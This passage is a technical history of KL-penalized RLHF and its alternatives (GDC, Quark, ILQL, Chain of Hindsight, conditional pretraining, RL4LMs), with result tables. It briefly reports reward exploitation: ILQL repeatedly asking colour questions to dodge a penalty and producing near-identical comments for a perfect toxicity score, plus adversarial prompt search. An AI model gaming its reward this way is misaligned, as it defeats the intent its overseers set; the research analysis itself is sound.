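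If several texts tie for the highest score, the objective has the same value whether the model writes all of them or repeats one. Ties are common when the reward is 1 for texts that pass a test and 0 for the rest.

The penalty opposes collapse in two ways, which *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) separates with the identity

−KL(π, ρ) = H(π) + E_π[ log ρ(y|x) ]

H(π) is the policy's entropy, which is higher when the output is more varied. The other term is higher when the reference model assigns the output a higher probability. OpenAI's entropy bonus had supplied only the entropy term. The 2025 work also proves that the best penalized policy gives some probability to every text the reference model could write, and concludes that the policy can't collapse. This guarantee is weak because the probability can be very small. At β = 0.2, the policy writes "fine" about once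 in 3,000 tries.

### Setting targets for the whole output

Some goals concern a model's whole set of outputs, such as having half of its biographies be about women, but a reward scores one text at a time. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) proposed a method for such goals, Generation with Distributional Control (GDC).

The user lists features that a program can detect and the share of texts that should have each one. Many distributions may meet these targets, and GDC aims for the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original model. Its probabilities are proportional to

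P(x) = ρ(x) · e^(λ₁φ₁(x) + λ₂φ₂(x) + …)

where x is now a whole text and φ₁(x) is 1 if the text has the first feature and 0 if it doesn't. This is the formula for π* with a sum of λ's in place of r/β. The program finds the λ's by sampling texts from the original model, weighting them as the formula says, and adjusting the λ's until the weighted shares are close to the targets.

For example, Khalifa and colleagues started from a GPT-2 that they had fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies, of which only 7.4% were about women. To reach 50%, each biography of a woman needs about 12.5 times its original weight relative to the others, so λ is log 12.5, or 2.5. GDC's contribution is a way to calculate this value. PPO could in principle aim for the same distribution, with a reward of 2.5β for every biography of a woman, so Korbak and colleagues go too far when they say that penalized rewards are not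 equipped for such targets.

If every target is 100%, the formula preserves the relative odds of texts with the required features and gives all other texts a probability of zero.

The formula gives relative probabilities but no quick way to generate text, so GDC trains a policy to imitate the target. It samples texts from a model q, at first the original GPT-2, and does next-token training on each with a weight of P(x)/q(x). A text that is twice as common in the target as in q counts double. Whenever the policy gets closer to the target than q is, GDC replaces q with the policy. Replacing q speeds up training most for rare features. The original GPT-2 used the word "Vampire" in only about one text in 10,000, so its samples would contain few examples.

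### What GPT-2 wrote

Khalifa and colleagues tested the method on 17 tasks where the goal was for 100% of outputs to meet a condition, such as including the word "Paris" or satisfying a sentiment classifier. They compared it with PPO plus a KL penalty and with REINFORCE, a simple policy gradient method, without the penalty.

REINFORCE met the targets fastest, but its samples included phrases like "highest quality performance performance performance". Another REINFORCE run used P(x) as the reward, which is highest for the most likely text that passes the test. On the "very positive" task, all 10,000 samples from that policy were the same text, which began "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" This run used the same information about the target as GDC but maximized P(x) instead of matching the distribution.

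PPO with the penalty did poorly on this task too. One text made up 4,418 of its 10,000 samples, and another made up 3,560. With a reward of 0 or 1, the penalty formula multiplies the probability of every passing text by the same factor, so those texts should have kept the relative odds they had in GPT-2. The published samples from GDC, which trained a policy toward those same odds, each appeared only once. PPO had apparently missed the optimum of its objective, and the researchers found its training unstable across the tasks.

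GDC's weakness was that many of its texts failed the test. It fell short of several biography targets as well.

| Task | Feature | Target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One target | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
| Four targets at once | Art | 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| | Science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| | Business | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| | Sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |
| Two targets at once | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 28.8% |
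| | Science | 100% | 1.2% | 74.7% |

Part of the shortfall may come from a loose stopping threshold. The program stopped adjusting the λ's once the squared error fell below 0.01, which for a single target allows an error of up to 10 percentage points. It could have stopped at 40% women before the policy began training.

GPT-2 also had trouble learning a strict rule from examples. The researchers sampled a million texts over about 48 hours, kept the 4,600 that contained "amazing", and fine-tuned GPT-2 on most of them in the ordinary way. When the model best predicted held-out examples, only 56% of the texts it generated contained the word. The share rose further only as the model began to memorize its training data.

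### Drift, success and variety

Korbak and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2022 on ten tasks with the smallest GPT-2. They also added a baseline, a correction that makes GDC's updates less noisy, much as a value function does for PPO. The baseline made the most difference with small batches. On the "amazing" task, with 256 texts per batch, GDC with the baseline reached a 50% success rate after a million samples, while the original version never did. Each run took about five days on two V100 cards, compared with two hours for TRL's film-review run.

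These are their results for positive sentiment. The last column measures how much the samples overlap with one another, so lower is more varied.

| Method | Positive texts | KL from GPT-2, in nats | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | 17% | 0 | 0.81 |
| REINFORCE, no penalty | 100% | 80.1 | 0.95 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 98% | 6.0 | 0.91 |
| GDC | 59% | 1.9 | 0.87 |
| GDC with baseline | 60% | 1.9 | 0.87 |

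PPO stayed near 6 nats from GPT-2 because the researchers had set the KL controller to that distance. They estimated that GDC's target, in which every text is positive, is only about 2 nats away. PPO therefore moved roughly three times as far as the task required, which may explain some of its lost variety. A comparison at equal distances would have been fairer.

Neither method is clearly better. A writing assistant for novelists might benefit more from variety, but a method that fails 40% of the time would be useless in a system meant to avoid offensive text.

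The two methods also measure distance in opposite directions. PPO with a penalty minimizes KL(π, π*), and GDC minimizes KL(p, π), where p is its target. The direction matters when the policy can't match the target exactly. Suppose the target is half news and half reviews, and the policy writes almost only news. If that news follows the target's distribution of news, KL(π, p) stays at or below log 2 (about 0.69) however rare the reviews become, while KL(p, π) grows without limit. GDC therefore penalizes losing either kind of text much more strongly.

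*Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) tested several other measures of distance and found that none was best in every case. The Jensen-Shannon divergence often did much better than the divergence used in GDC, and the differences persisted in larger models. The cause of collapse is still disputed. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes repetitive solutions in reasoning models to the direction of the divergence, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to the average-reward objective and describes the KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning.

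### The penalty as Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, the probabilities before seeing evidence, and updates it to a posterior. Korbak, Perez and Buckley argue that RLHF does the same, with the reference model as the prior, the reward as the evidence, and π* as the posterior.

The match is exact if β is 1 and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is, say, inoffensive. Then e^r is that probability, and π* is the distribution of the reference model's texts given that they are inoffensive. If a classifier gives one text a 90% chance of being inoffensive and another 10%, the update multiplies the odds of the first against the second by 9. Lowering β makes the reward count as stronger evidence. Halving it, for example, squares the factor of 9 to 81, as if two independent observers had reported the same thing.

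Many rewards fit this reading less neatly. OpenAI's simulated sentiment task used the classifier's log odds. A text that is 99% likely to be positive and one that is 99.9% likely have nearly the same log probability, so the Bayesian update would give them nearly equal extra weight. But their odds are 99 to 1 and 999 to 1, so with log odds as the reward and β at 1, the second text gets about ten times as much extra weight, which narrows the output.

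The Bayesian view separates choosing a target from reaching it, which helps to diagnose failures. OpenAI's summarizers learned to copy because the raters' choices had defined the wrong target, a problem that better ratings could help with. The PPO policy that kept writing two texts had a sensible target but failed to reach it, and better ratings could not help with that.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley go further and suggest that reinforcement learning may be the wrong framework for training language models. They argue that RLHF succeeds because it matches a distribution, since reward maximization without a KL term leads to collapse, while GDC works without maximizing a reward. This is a generous description of GDC, which made only 60% of texts positive. Other evidence suggests that the exact target matters less than staying close to the starting model. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023)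 says that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training at the same KL divergence. It cites a finding that the penalty raised the score used in training but not the true reward it stood for.

The theory also did not explain why the average reward in Anthropic's RLHF experiments rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The formula does give such a curve in the simple case where the reference model's scores follow a normal distribution. If their standard deviation is s, the best policy at each β raises the average reward by s · √(2 · KL). But this curve compares the best policies at different values of β and does not describe how reward changes during a single training run.

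### What the theory assumes

The formula only reweights what the reference model already writes, so it preserves that model's faults along with its variety. If a reward for good prose were unrelated to gender, the best policy would still write about women in 7.4% of its biographies. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that a KL penalty helps preserve variety when the base model is capable, but may hold back learning when the base model is weak, as GPT-2 was at most tasks beyond style.

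The largest assumption is that the reward is correct. Suppose the reward model in the film example is wrong about "superb", which really deserves 0. The untrained model's average true reward is 0.20. At β = 1 the best policy raises it to 0.27, because it also writes "good" more often. At β = 0.2 the average true reward falls to 0.01, while the average score from the reward model is 1.99. A moderate penalty limits the damage from such an error but can't correct it. Measures of variety might not reveal the error either, since a policy could write thousands of different reviews that all contain the same overrated word.

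## 2022 to early 2023: reward-conditioned and offline training instead of PPO

PPO had a well-defined objective but often failed to achieve it on GPT-2, and it was demanding to run. A full setup keeps four networks in memory, and the policy has to generate new text throughout training. When a run failed, the cause could be the sampling settings or the scale of the scores as easily as the reward itself.

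In 2022 and early 2023, four groups based mostly at universities looked for simpler methods, closer to ordinary next-token training. They drew on two ideas. Reward-conditioned training puts a label in front of each text to show how well it scored, trains the model to predict the text from the label, and then asks for the best label. Offline training learns from a fixed collection of scored texts, so the policy doesn't have to write anything during training. (Other researchers kept PPO and modified it, as with NLPO, which limits the tokens the policy can choose from.)

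In 2019, Natasha Jaques and colleagues had already trained dialogue models offline by estimating the value of each possible next token. Their method needed probabilities from a separate language model throughout training. In *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022) adapted this method to GPT-2 and found that it was very unstable and often produced incomprehensible text, though they noted that more careful tuning might have helped.

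The other forerunner was the Decision Transformer of 2021, which represents a game's states, rewards and actions as a sequence of tokens. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* explains it with the Atari game Breakout. A transformer learns to predict the actions from records of human play. By default it would play like a typical human, so the user gets better play by asking for the actions that go with a high reward.

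### Quark: sorting the model's own samples

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, applied this idea to GPT-2 and added repeated sampling. Their program starts with a pool of GPT-2's own continuations, each with a score. It sorts the pool by score and cuts it into equal groups, usually five. Each group gets a new token of its own, r₁ for the worst and r₅ for the best. GPT-2 then trains to predict each continuation y from its prompt x and its group's token r_k, with the loss

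loss = −log π(y | x, r_k) + β · Σ_t KL(ρ_t, π_t)

where ρ_t and π_t are the reference model's and the policy's probabilities for the token at position t. After a period of training, the policy writes new continuations with r₅ in front of each prompt. The program adds these to the pool and sorts everything again, so a text that started in the best group can drop to a lower one as better texts arrive. In the toxicity runs, the program stopped to sample only 16 times over 8,000 updates. Once training is over, the user puts r₅ in front of every prompt.

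The first part of the loss is ordinary next-token training. The second is a KL penalty. Unlike PPO's, it measures the divergence from the reference model to the policy, the direction that most strongly penalizes giving low probability to text the reference model would write. It also sums the divergence over the whole vocabulary instead of estimating it from the sampled token. An exact divergence can't be negative, so the penalty can't reward the policy for drifting away from the reference model, as had happened with some TRL policies.

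Sorting also makes the scale of the scores irrelevant. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the groups unchanged, so a classifier with an unusual range won't break the training. But sorting discards the size of the differences between scores. If every text in the pool scores between 0.001 and 0.003, a fifth of them still get the best label.

### Quark against PPO

To reduce toxicity, Lu and colleagues trained GPT-2 large with 85,000 prompts likely to lead to offensive text. The reward came from Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier. They tested the trained model on 10,000 other prompts, with 25 continuations for each, and on prompts for short stories. They compared it with methods including GeDi and DExperts, which leave GPT-2 unchanged and use other models to adjust its token probabilities during generation.

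| Method | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | The same, for story prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 52.0% | 61.0% | 11.3 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 5.0% | 60.0 |
| DExperts | 12.8% | 15.6% | 32.4 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 4.4% | 4.8% | 14.3 |
| Quark | 3.5% | 1.8% | 12.5 |

Perplexity, shown here for the first set of prompts, measures how improbable the text is according to a larger GPT-2. Lower perplexity usually means more fluent text, although repetitive text can also score low. Quark and PPO did far better than the methods that only adjust generation. The gap between Quark and PPO is small, and there are no error bars because the researchers didn't have the budget for enough repeat runs.

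Human raters on Mechanical Turk found smaller differences. On the first set of prompts, they judged Quark's text less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%. Quark and PPO tied at 12% each, although the paper's text says that Quark beat every alternative. Quark beat PPO on story prompts, 15% to 8%, and raters found its text more fluent than PPO's on both sets.

The results for sentiment were similar. On prompts where GPT-2's continuations were never positive, 47% of Quark's were positive, compared with 43% of PPO's and 36% of DExperts'. One classifier again provided both the reward and the test score. It was trained on film reviews, and language about films appeared in PPO's samples, such as "My first gripe with this film" after a prompt about how Americans compare with Western Europeans. OpenAI's policy had similarly brought product-review language into fiction.

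The third task was to reduce repetition, which Branwen had tried and failed to remove from his tunes. GPT-2 small continued Wikipedia articles, always choosing the most probable token, which makes repetition worse. The reward was a formula based on the share of two-, three- and four-token sequences that occur more than once. Unlike Branwen's reward model, the formula detects every exact repetition of these sequences. The researchers also tried unlikelihood training, which directly lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared.

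| Training | Repeated token pairs | Overall human rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token training only | 69% | 1.96 |
| Quark | 40% | 2.77 |
| Unlikelihood | 24% | 3.00 |
| Quark and unlikelihood | 19% | 3.87 |
| The original Wikipedia text | | 4.07 |

Lu and colleagues did not test PPO on this task. Raters scored the combined method close to Wikipedia, even though its published sample contradicts itself by having an air force officer hold a post until his death in 1953 and then marry in 1963. The model trained only on next-token prediction had promoted the same officer to lieutenant colonel almost every year. Fixing the repetition made the text readable enough for its factual inconsistencies to show.

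### Which parts of Quark mattered

Further toxicity tests separated the effects of Quark's labels and its sampling. When all the samples came from the original GPT-2, 18% of validation prompts still led to a toxic continuation. Sampling from the policy as it improved reduced this to 3.5%. The labels alone reduced toxicity a lot, but most of the remaining improvement depended on new samples, so Quark is not an offline method.

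The low-scoring texts were useful too. Training only on the best group reduced the toxic share to 1.4%, but perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9, and the share of distinct token pairs fell from 0.79 to 0.43. Labeling the low-scoring texts lets the model keep learning English from them without imitating them when it writes.

The KL penalty mattered little in Quark. Without it, the toxic share was 3.1% and perplexity rose only to 13.3, whereas OpenAI's PPO policy without a penalty had produced gibberish. This is probably because Quark trains the policy to imitate a fifth of a large pool of texts, while PPO without a penalty can put all its probability on a single text.

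### ILQL: estimating the value of each token

Snell and colleagues at Berkeley developed implicit language Q-learning (ILQL) for conversations, where sampling new text during training requires a person to reply to it. ILQL avoids this by training only on recorded text with rewards.

A network based on GPT-2 small estimates two quantities. Q(h, a) is the reward to expect if the next token is a and the text so far is h. V(h) is the value of the text so far, before anyone has chosen the next token. The network learns Q by comparing it with the reward R received at that token, if any, plus the value of the longer text h′:

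loss for Q = ( R + γ · V(h′) − Q(h, a) )²

Here γ is 0.99, which slightly discounts later rewards. For V, the loss uses the gap u = Q(h, a) − V(h):

loss for V = τ · u² if u is positive, and (1 − τ) · u² if u is negative

This is called an expectile loss. With τ at 0.5, V settles at the average of the Q values in the data. A higher τ penalizes underestimates more than overestimates, which moves V toward the value of the best choice in the data.

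Snell and colleagues illustrate why this helps with film reviews. Suppose that reviews beginning "The movie was" all score 6. Of those beginning "The movie wasn't", 80% score 0 and 20% score 10, because a few continue with something like "wasn't just good, it was superb". The averages are 6 and 2, so a model that uses averages will avoid "wasn't". With τ at 0.9, the value of "The movie wasn't" rises to 6.9, so the model can choose that opening and steer toward the good ending. The researchers call the version that uses averages single-step RL, and it is their main comparison.

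A high τ is risky when rewards are noisy. Few long texts share the same opening, so the network may be unable to distinguish a good choice from one that scored well by luck. The researchers set τ to only 0.6 on their noisiest task.

Another problem is that the data contains no evidence about most tokens. After "The movie", almost every word in the vocabulary is absent from the reviews, and the network could give any of them a high Q by mistake. ILQL therefore adds a conservative term to the loss:

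−α · log( e^Q(h, a) / Σ e^Q(h, a′) )

where a is the token in the data and the sum covers every token a′ in the vocabulary. This has the same form as the next-token loss, with Q values in place of the model's usual outputs. It raises Q for tokens that people actually wrote and lowers it for the rest.

ILQL doesn't train a new policy from these values. A second GPT-2 learns to imitate the data in the ordinary way, and the program adjusts its token probabilities π_data at generation time:

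π(a | h) ∝ π_data(a | h) · e^( w · (Q(h, a) − V(h)) )

This resembles the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, applied one token at a time, with w in place of 1/β. The user can change w without retraining. In a toxic comment about a site whose moderators "censor your comments", ILQL gave the word "censor" an advantage, Q − V, of −0.9. Setting w to 4 divides the odds of choosing that word over one with zero advantage by 37, and setting w to 32 divides them by about 3 trillion.

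ILQL removed sampling from training but didn't save much memory. It needs two transformers to generate text and three during training, when a slowly changing copy of the value network provides stable targets. Training took about twice as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

### Word games and questions about pictures

The first test was Wordle, in which a player has six attempts to guess a five-letter word and learns after each one which letters were right. Each wrong guess lowered the score by 1 point. Snell and colleagues collected 214,930 human games from Twitter. The tweets showed only the colored squares, so the researchers filled in words that fitted them. ILQL scored −2.13 on average, single-step RL −2.23 and ordinary imitation −2.61, while a hand-written strategy scored −1.75. ILQL's advantage over single-step RL was only a tenth of a guess. The difference was much clearer on artificial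 games designed so that good and bad players opened in the same way, but there the researchers compared the two methods' Q values, not their scores.

In the second test, the model asked questions about a picture it couldn't see, and another program answered. The model lost 1 point each turn until the answers were good enough to identify the picture. In one variant, it lost 2 more points whenever the answer was exactly "yes" or "no". A stricter variant also penalized answers such as "I can't tell".

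| Method | Standard reward | Penalty for "yes" and "no" | Stricter penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating all the data | −5.25 | −10.85 | −15.16 |
| Imitating the best-scoring dialogues | −5.07 | −7.48 | −9.13 |
| Single-step RL | −5.14 | −5.91 | −7.63 |
| ILQL | −5.21 | −5.57 | −6.57 |

On the standard reward, no method improved much on imitation, because the people in the data already asked good questions. ILQL helped when the reward favored something the data rarely contained. However, it found a crude way to avoid the strict penalty for yes or no answers: it kept asking about color, because those questions almost never get such answers. Given a picture of tour buses, it asked the color of people's shirts, then their pants, then their shirts and pants again.

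### A perfect toxicity score

The Reddit test used 4 million comments and OpenAI's toxicity filter. A reply lost 10 points if the filter rated it toxic and 5 if it rated it moderately toxic. ILQL averaged 0, the highest possible score, which the paper presents as clearly better than ordinary fine-tuning on non-toxic comments. The appendix gives each model's entropy, which is higher for more varied text.

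| Method | w | Average score | Entropy, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating all comments | | −3.51 | 138 |
| Imitating non-toxic comments | | −0.74 | 81 |
| ILQL | 4 | −0.47 | 151 |
| ILQL | 8 | −0.12 | 79 |
| ILQL | 32 | 0.00 | 2 |
| Single-step RL | 8 | −0.07 | 38 |
| Single-step RL | 32 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

The perfect score came from a policy that wrote nearly the same thing every time. Single-step RL at the same setting produced comments with no measurable overlap with real replies, as would happen if they were empty. Empty comments would also avoid toxicity, just as empty summaries avoid being unfaithful to their source.

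The more moderate settings are better evidence for the method. With w at 4, ILQL's comments were less toxic and more varied than those of the model trained only on non-toxic comments. ILQL was also less affected by bad labels. When the researchers randomly relabeled moderately toxic comments as either harmless or very toxic, the score of the model trained on filtered data fell to −1.61, because it now imitated toxic comments mislabeled as harmless. ILQL with w at 8 scored −0.23. Estimating an average reward cancels out these random errors, but it wouldn't correct a mistake that every rater makes.

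In a small study with 41 people, raters called 43 of 159 comments from the ordinary fine-tuned model toxic, 12 of 158 from the filtered one, 4 of 164 from ILQL at w = 4 and none of 164 at w = 32. They agreed almost unanimously that the text was more varied at w = 4 than at w = 32. But when Snell and colleagues trained models to write comments that would get upvotes, raters couldn't evaluate the result. Many comments were as short as "Thank you", and their popularity depended on the conversation and the community. The comments were already fluent, and a better language model would not have made them easier to judge.

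### Chain of Hindsight: showing the model a bad answer first

By February 2023 outsiders were also training larger models. Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023) used GPT-J and Meta's OPT models in *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback*. They turned each human comparison into a single text containing the prompt, a phrase such as "a bad answer is", the answer the rater rejected, "a good answer is", and the answer the rater chose. They then trained the model to predict the tokens in the answers, but not those in the phrases around them. To get a good answer after training, the user adds only the positive phrase.

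Unlike in Quark, the model can see a worse answer while it learns to write a better one. The two answers are often nearly the same, so the model could do well by copying. To discourage this, the researchers randomly hid up to 5% of the earlier tokens. They also mixed ordinary web text into the training data to preserve the model's general abilities.

The comparisons came from OpenAI's public datasets of summaries and answers to factual questions, and from Anthropic's public conversation data. Seventy-five hired raters then compared the new model's summaries and replies with those of models trained in other ways on the same data.

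| Alternative | Summaries: Chain of Hindsight preferred | Alternative preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| The untrained base model | 57.5% | 19.9% | 22.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the chosen answers | 44.0% | 28.2% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuning with a single "good" or "bad" label | 42.3% | 29.6% | 28.2% |
| RLHF with PPO | 45.3% | 30.8% | 24.0% |

Raters preferred Chain of Hindsight in 37% of dialogue comparisons and PPO in 23%, and the other 40% were ties. The researchers replaced the assistant's messages in existing conversations with the new model's, so the human's next message might respond to something the new model hadn't written.

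The win over PPO is less informative than the comparison with single labels, because Liu and colleagues ran the PPO baseline themselves and PPO is hard to tune. The single-label comparison suggests that seeing the rejected answer helps, although raters compared only one trained model of each kind. The wording of the feedback mattered much less. Models trained with varied phrases and with plain "good" and "bad" tied in 74% of comparisons. Three of the published templates have the answers reversed, with the preferred one after a negative phrase such as "bad" or "you are an unhelpful assistant". This is probably a misprint, but a similar reversal had produced OpenAI's "maximally bad" model.

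Chain of Hindsight performed slightly worse than fine-tuning only on good answers when the models were small, but it gained an advantage as model size increased. A small model may not process English well enough to make use of the phrase "a bad answer is".

### Putting the labels into pretraining

The methods so far all start with a model that has already learned to write offensive text, then try to change its behavior. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues instead used feedback from the start of training. They trained networks the size of GPT-2 small from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens, with three separate goals: avoiding toxic text, avoiding personal information such as email addresses, and writing Python code that follows the language's style guide. An automated toxicity classifier, personal information detector and style checker provided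 the rewards.

"Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences" compared ordinary pretraining with five alternatives. Conditional training puts a special token meaning "good" or "bad" before each sentence or line of code. Filtering drops the worst documents. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the tokens in bad passages. The other two methods, from offline reinforcement learning, give more weight to passages with higher rewards.

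Conditional training gave the best overall balance. Its samples had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining, and the model was slightly better at predicting the last word of a passage. Filtering also reduced unwanted text, and did so best for code style, but on two of the three tasks it harmed the model's general ability most.

The two weighting methods barely helped. The simpler one multiplies each sentence's training loss by e^(R/β), and for toxicity R runs from −1 for certainly toxic to 0 for certainly harmless. The researchers set β to 1, so a certainly toxic sentence still counts 37% as much as a harmless one. The model therefore still learns to imitate toxic sentences, with no label to distinguish them from harmless ones.

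Feedback worked better the earlier it began. The score for personal information, where lower is better, was 0.0013 when conditional training covered all of pretraining. With the best fine-tuning method, it was 0.0018 when feedback began halfway through training and 0.0023 when it covered only the last tenth. Korbak and colleagues conclude that it is more effective to avoid learning bad behavior than to learn it and then unlearn it. They tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left it out because it was not competitive with the other fine-tuning methods, so their experiment doesn't show that pretraining with labels beats PPO.

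They also had a larger OpenAI model search for prompts that would provoke bad output, over ten rounds. The worst prompts for the ordinary model, which were mostly insults, led to replies with an average toxicity of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the conditional model's worst prompts. But the replies were still getting worse in the tenth round, so a more persistent attacker would probably have found more effective prompts. The model trained with unlikelihood resisted these attacks best on toxicity, but it was very poor at predicting the last word of a passage.

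### Data, exploitation and the starting model

| Method | Starting model | Feedback | New samples during training | Networks trained or kept as a reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quark | GPT-2 small and large | Automatic scores for its own samples | Yes | 2 |
| ILQL | GPT-2 small | Scores for recorded text | No | 3 |
| Chain of Hindsight | GPT-J and OPT | Human comparisons | No | 1 |
| Conditional pretraining | None | Automatic scores for 3.32 billion tokens | No | 1 |

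Quark needs the least existing data, only prompts and a classifier, but it uses the classifier repeatedly. Conditional pretraining needs by far the most text, although a program can score it cheaply. Chain of Hindsight depended entirely on human comparisons but reused ones that OpenAI and Anthropic had paid for. ILQL also learned from human judgments in one experiment, using Reddit users' votes on comments.

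Quark is probably the most exposed to reward exploitation. Like PPO, it samples from the improving policy and promotes whatever scores best, including text that the classifier has misjudged. Imitating a fixed dataset repeats such mistakes only about as often as they occur in the data. In the Sudoku experiments of Pang and colleagues, imitation did far better than reinforcement learning when some labels were wrong. Conditional pretraining and Chain of Hindsight should be similarly protected. ILQL is protected only when w is low, as its nearly identical Reddit comments show. Chain of Hindsight also has no reward model to exploit, but it would still learn any shortcut that the raters took.

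The methods depend on the starting model to different degrees. ILQL's Wordle player began with random weights, so its performance depended on whether the recorded games contained good moves. Quark can reinforce only what the model sometimes writes, but behavior learned on one kind of prompt may transfer to another. That would explain how the model learned to write positive continuations of prompts that GPT-2 had always continued negatively. Chain of Hindsight relies most on the starting model, because its labels are English phrases that the model has to interpret.

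### Would a "5 stars" label have worked?

When Branwen took up preference learning in 2019, he considered the much simpler method of putting a rating in front of each training text and then asking GPT-2 for a poem with "5 stars". He thought this would probably fail even with a lot of rated text, because quality is subtler than an author's name or a genre.

He was too pessimistic about properties that a classifier can detect in a sentence. Labels on GPT-2's original samples were enough to cut toxic output by more than half, and two labels, "good" and "bad", worked throughout pretraining. But toxicity is more like genre than poetic merit, so the single-label models of Liu and colleagues are a closer test, since human raters had judged the overall quality of the summaries. Those models did better than plain fine-tuning on automatic measures and almost as well as PPO, which suggests that a quality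 label can work on a 6-billion-parameter model.

However, conditioning a model on a reward doesn't guarantee that it will earn that reward. Snell and colleagues trained a Decision Transformer on the picture questions and asked it for various total rewards. When they asked for −4, it got −10.3, about the same as when they asked for −9. When they asked for 0, the highest possible reward, it got −6.7. This was much better than imitation but worse than ILQL, and the model had learned only a loose connection between the requested reward and its behavior.

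None of these groups tested poetry or music, so their results didn't resolve Branwen's doubt about the best poems. A "5 stars" label prompts the model to write text like the best in the dataset. Quark got well beyond its first samples only by generating more, scoring them and raising the standard for the top label. Doing the same for poems would have required a reliable judge, which Branwen didn't have.

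### Less toxic text, and a label for the worst of it

These experiments showed that researchers could greatly reduce some kinds of unwanted text in small models without PPO. The large reductions were mostly in classifier scores, usually from the same classifier that had supplied the reward. Human raters confirmed that Quark and ILQL made GPT-2 less toxic. However, Korbak and colleagues used no human raters, so a toxic sentence that their classifier missed would have counted as non-toxic in both training and testing.

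Some researchers hoped that conditioning would be safer than reinforcement learning, partly because a user can ask for a good score without asking for the highest possible one, which might make strange text less likely. *A library for safety research in conditioning on RLHF tasks* provided code for adding numerical rewards to the prompts of GPT-2 and GPT-J so that others could investigate this.

Reward-conditioned training also creates a new hazard because the model learns to write the worst texts as well as the best, and anyone with the weights can request them with the right label. Lu and colleagues suggest deleting the tokens for the low-scoring groups before releasing a model. That would remove the easiest way to request toxic text, but the rest of the network would still have been trained on it.

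## 2022: a benchmark for reinforcement learning and the first story-writing tests

Quark and the other alternatives to PPO left open whether academics should use reinforcement learning at all. Reinforcement learning was much less stable than supervised training, in which a model imitates examples, and a group with a small budget could spend its money on more examples instead. Two papers from October 2022 argued that it was still worth using. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues, 2022) compared it with supervised training on standard language tasks. *Robust Preference Learning for Storytelling via Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (Castricato, Havrilla and colleagues, 2022) used it to train GPT-2 to write stories on a chosen subject.

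### Seven tasks, each scored in two ways

Ramamurthy and colleagues released RL4LMs, a library that can train most models in Hugging Face's format with PPO and similar algorithms, and GRUE, a set of tasks for comparing those algorithms. GRUE has seven tasks in the paper's introduction and results, but six in the abstract and part of the appendix. The six is probably left over from an earlier draft.

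| Task | What the model writes | Main preference measures | Naturalness measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | A favorable continuation of a film review | Sentiment classifier | Perplexity |
| CommonGen | A sentence using every word in a list | Share of words used, overlap with human sentences | SPICE |
| CNN/Daily Mail | A summary of a news article | Overlap with a human summary, factual consistency | BERTScore |
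| ToTTo | A description of highlighted cells in a Wikipedia table | Overlap with a human description and the table | BLEURT |
| WMT-16 | A German translation of English text | Overlap with a human translation | BERTScore |
| NarrativeQA | An answer to a question about a story | Overlap with a human answer | BERTScore |
| DailyDialog | A reply in a casual conversation | Overlap with a human reply, intent classifier | BERTScore |

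Preference measures test whether the output accomplishes the task, and naturalness measures test whether it reads well. The researchers trained each policy on a single measure but tested it on all the measures for its task, so a policy that had exploited its training measure would probably do badly on the others.

Most of the measures in both columns compare the output with something a person wrote, so "preference" is a loose term here. A policy that scores well on them produces text that resembles the reference, which may not be the text people would choose.

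The film task used the smallest GPT-2 model. The other six used T5-base, a Google model with 220 million parameters that takes one text as input and produces another.

### Generation as a sequence of decisions

RL4LMs treats writing as a series of actions, each of which adds one token to the text. The state is the text so far. As in TRL, the KL penalty applies at every token, but the model receives the score only at the end of the text.

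Ramamurthy and colleagues say that most earlier work had in effect treated the whole text as one action, because it gave every token full credit for the final score. They discounted the score instead. A token k steps before the end gets credit for

γ^k · score

The first token of a 48-token continuation gets credit for about 9% of the score when the discount factor γ is 0.95, and for the full score when γ is 1, as in TRL's film notebook.

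In the film task, removing the discount raised PPO's perplexity from 33.5 to 41.0 while the average sentiment score rose only from 0.61 to 0.65. One possible reason is that the KL charge for a token arrives at once, without any discount. Discounting the classifier's score therefore makes the penalty relatively stronger for the early tokens. (The appendix lists a γ of 0.99 among the film settings, so it isn't certain which value each run used.)

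They also report that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, often made the training loss diverge, and that a policy could earn high rewards in training but score badly in testing if it sampled text differently in the two.

### NLPO: choosing from a shorter list

GPT-2 chooses each token from its whole vocabulary, so it has far more options at every step than a player has in most games reinforcement learning was designed for. Ramamurthy and colleagues suspected that this was a main cause of PPO's instability. Their algorithm, Natural Language Policy Optimization (NLPO), is PPO with a shorter list of tokens to choose from.

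NLPO keeps a second copy of the policy, which it replaces with the current policy only every μ rounds. At each step, this older copy ranks the possible next tokens, and the program keeps the smallest group whose combined probability exceeds p, usually 0.9. The current policy then draws from that group alone:
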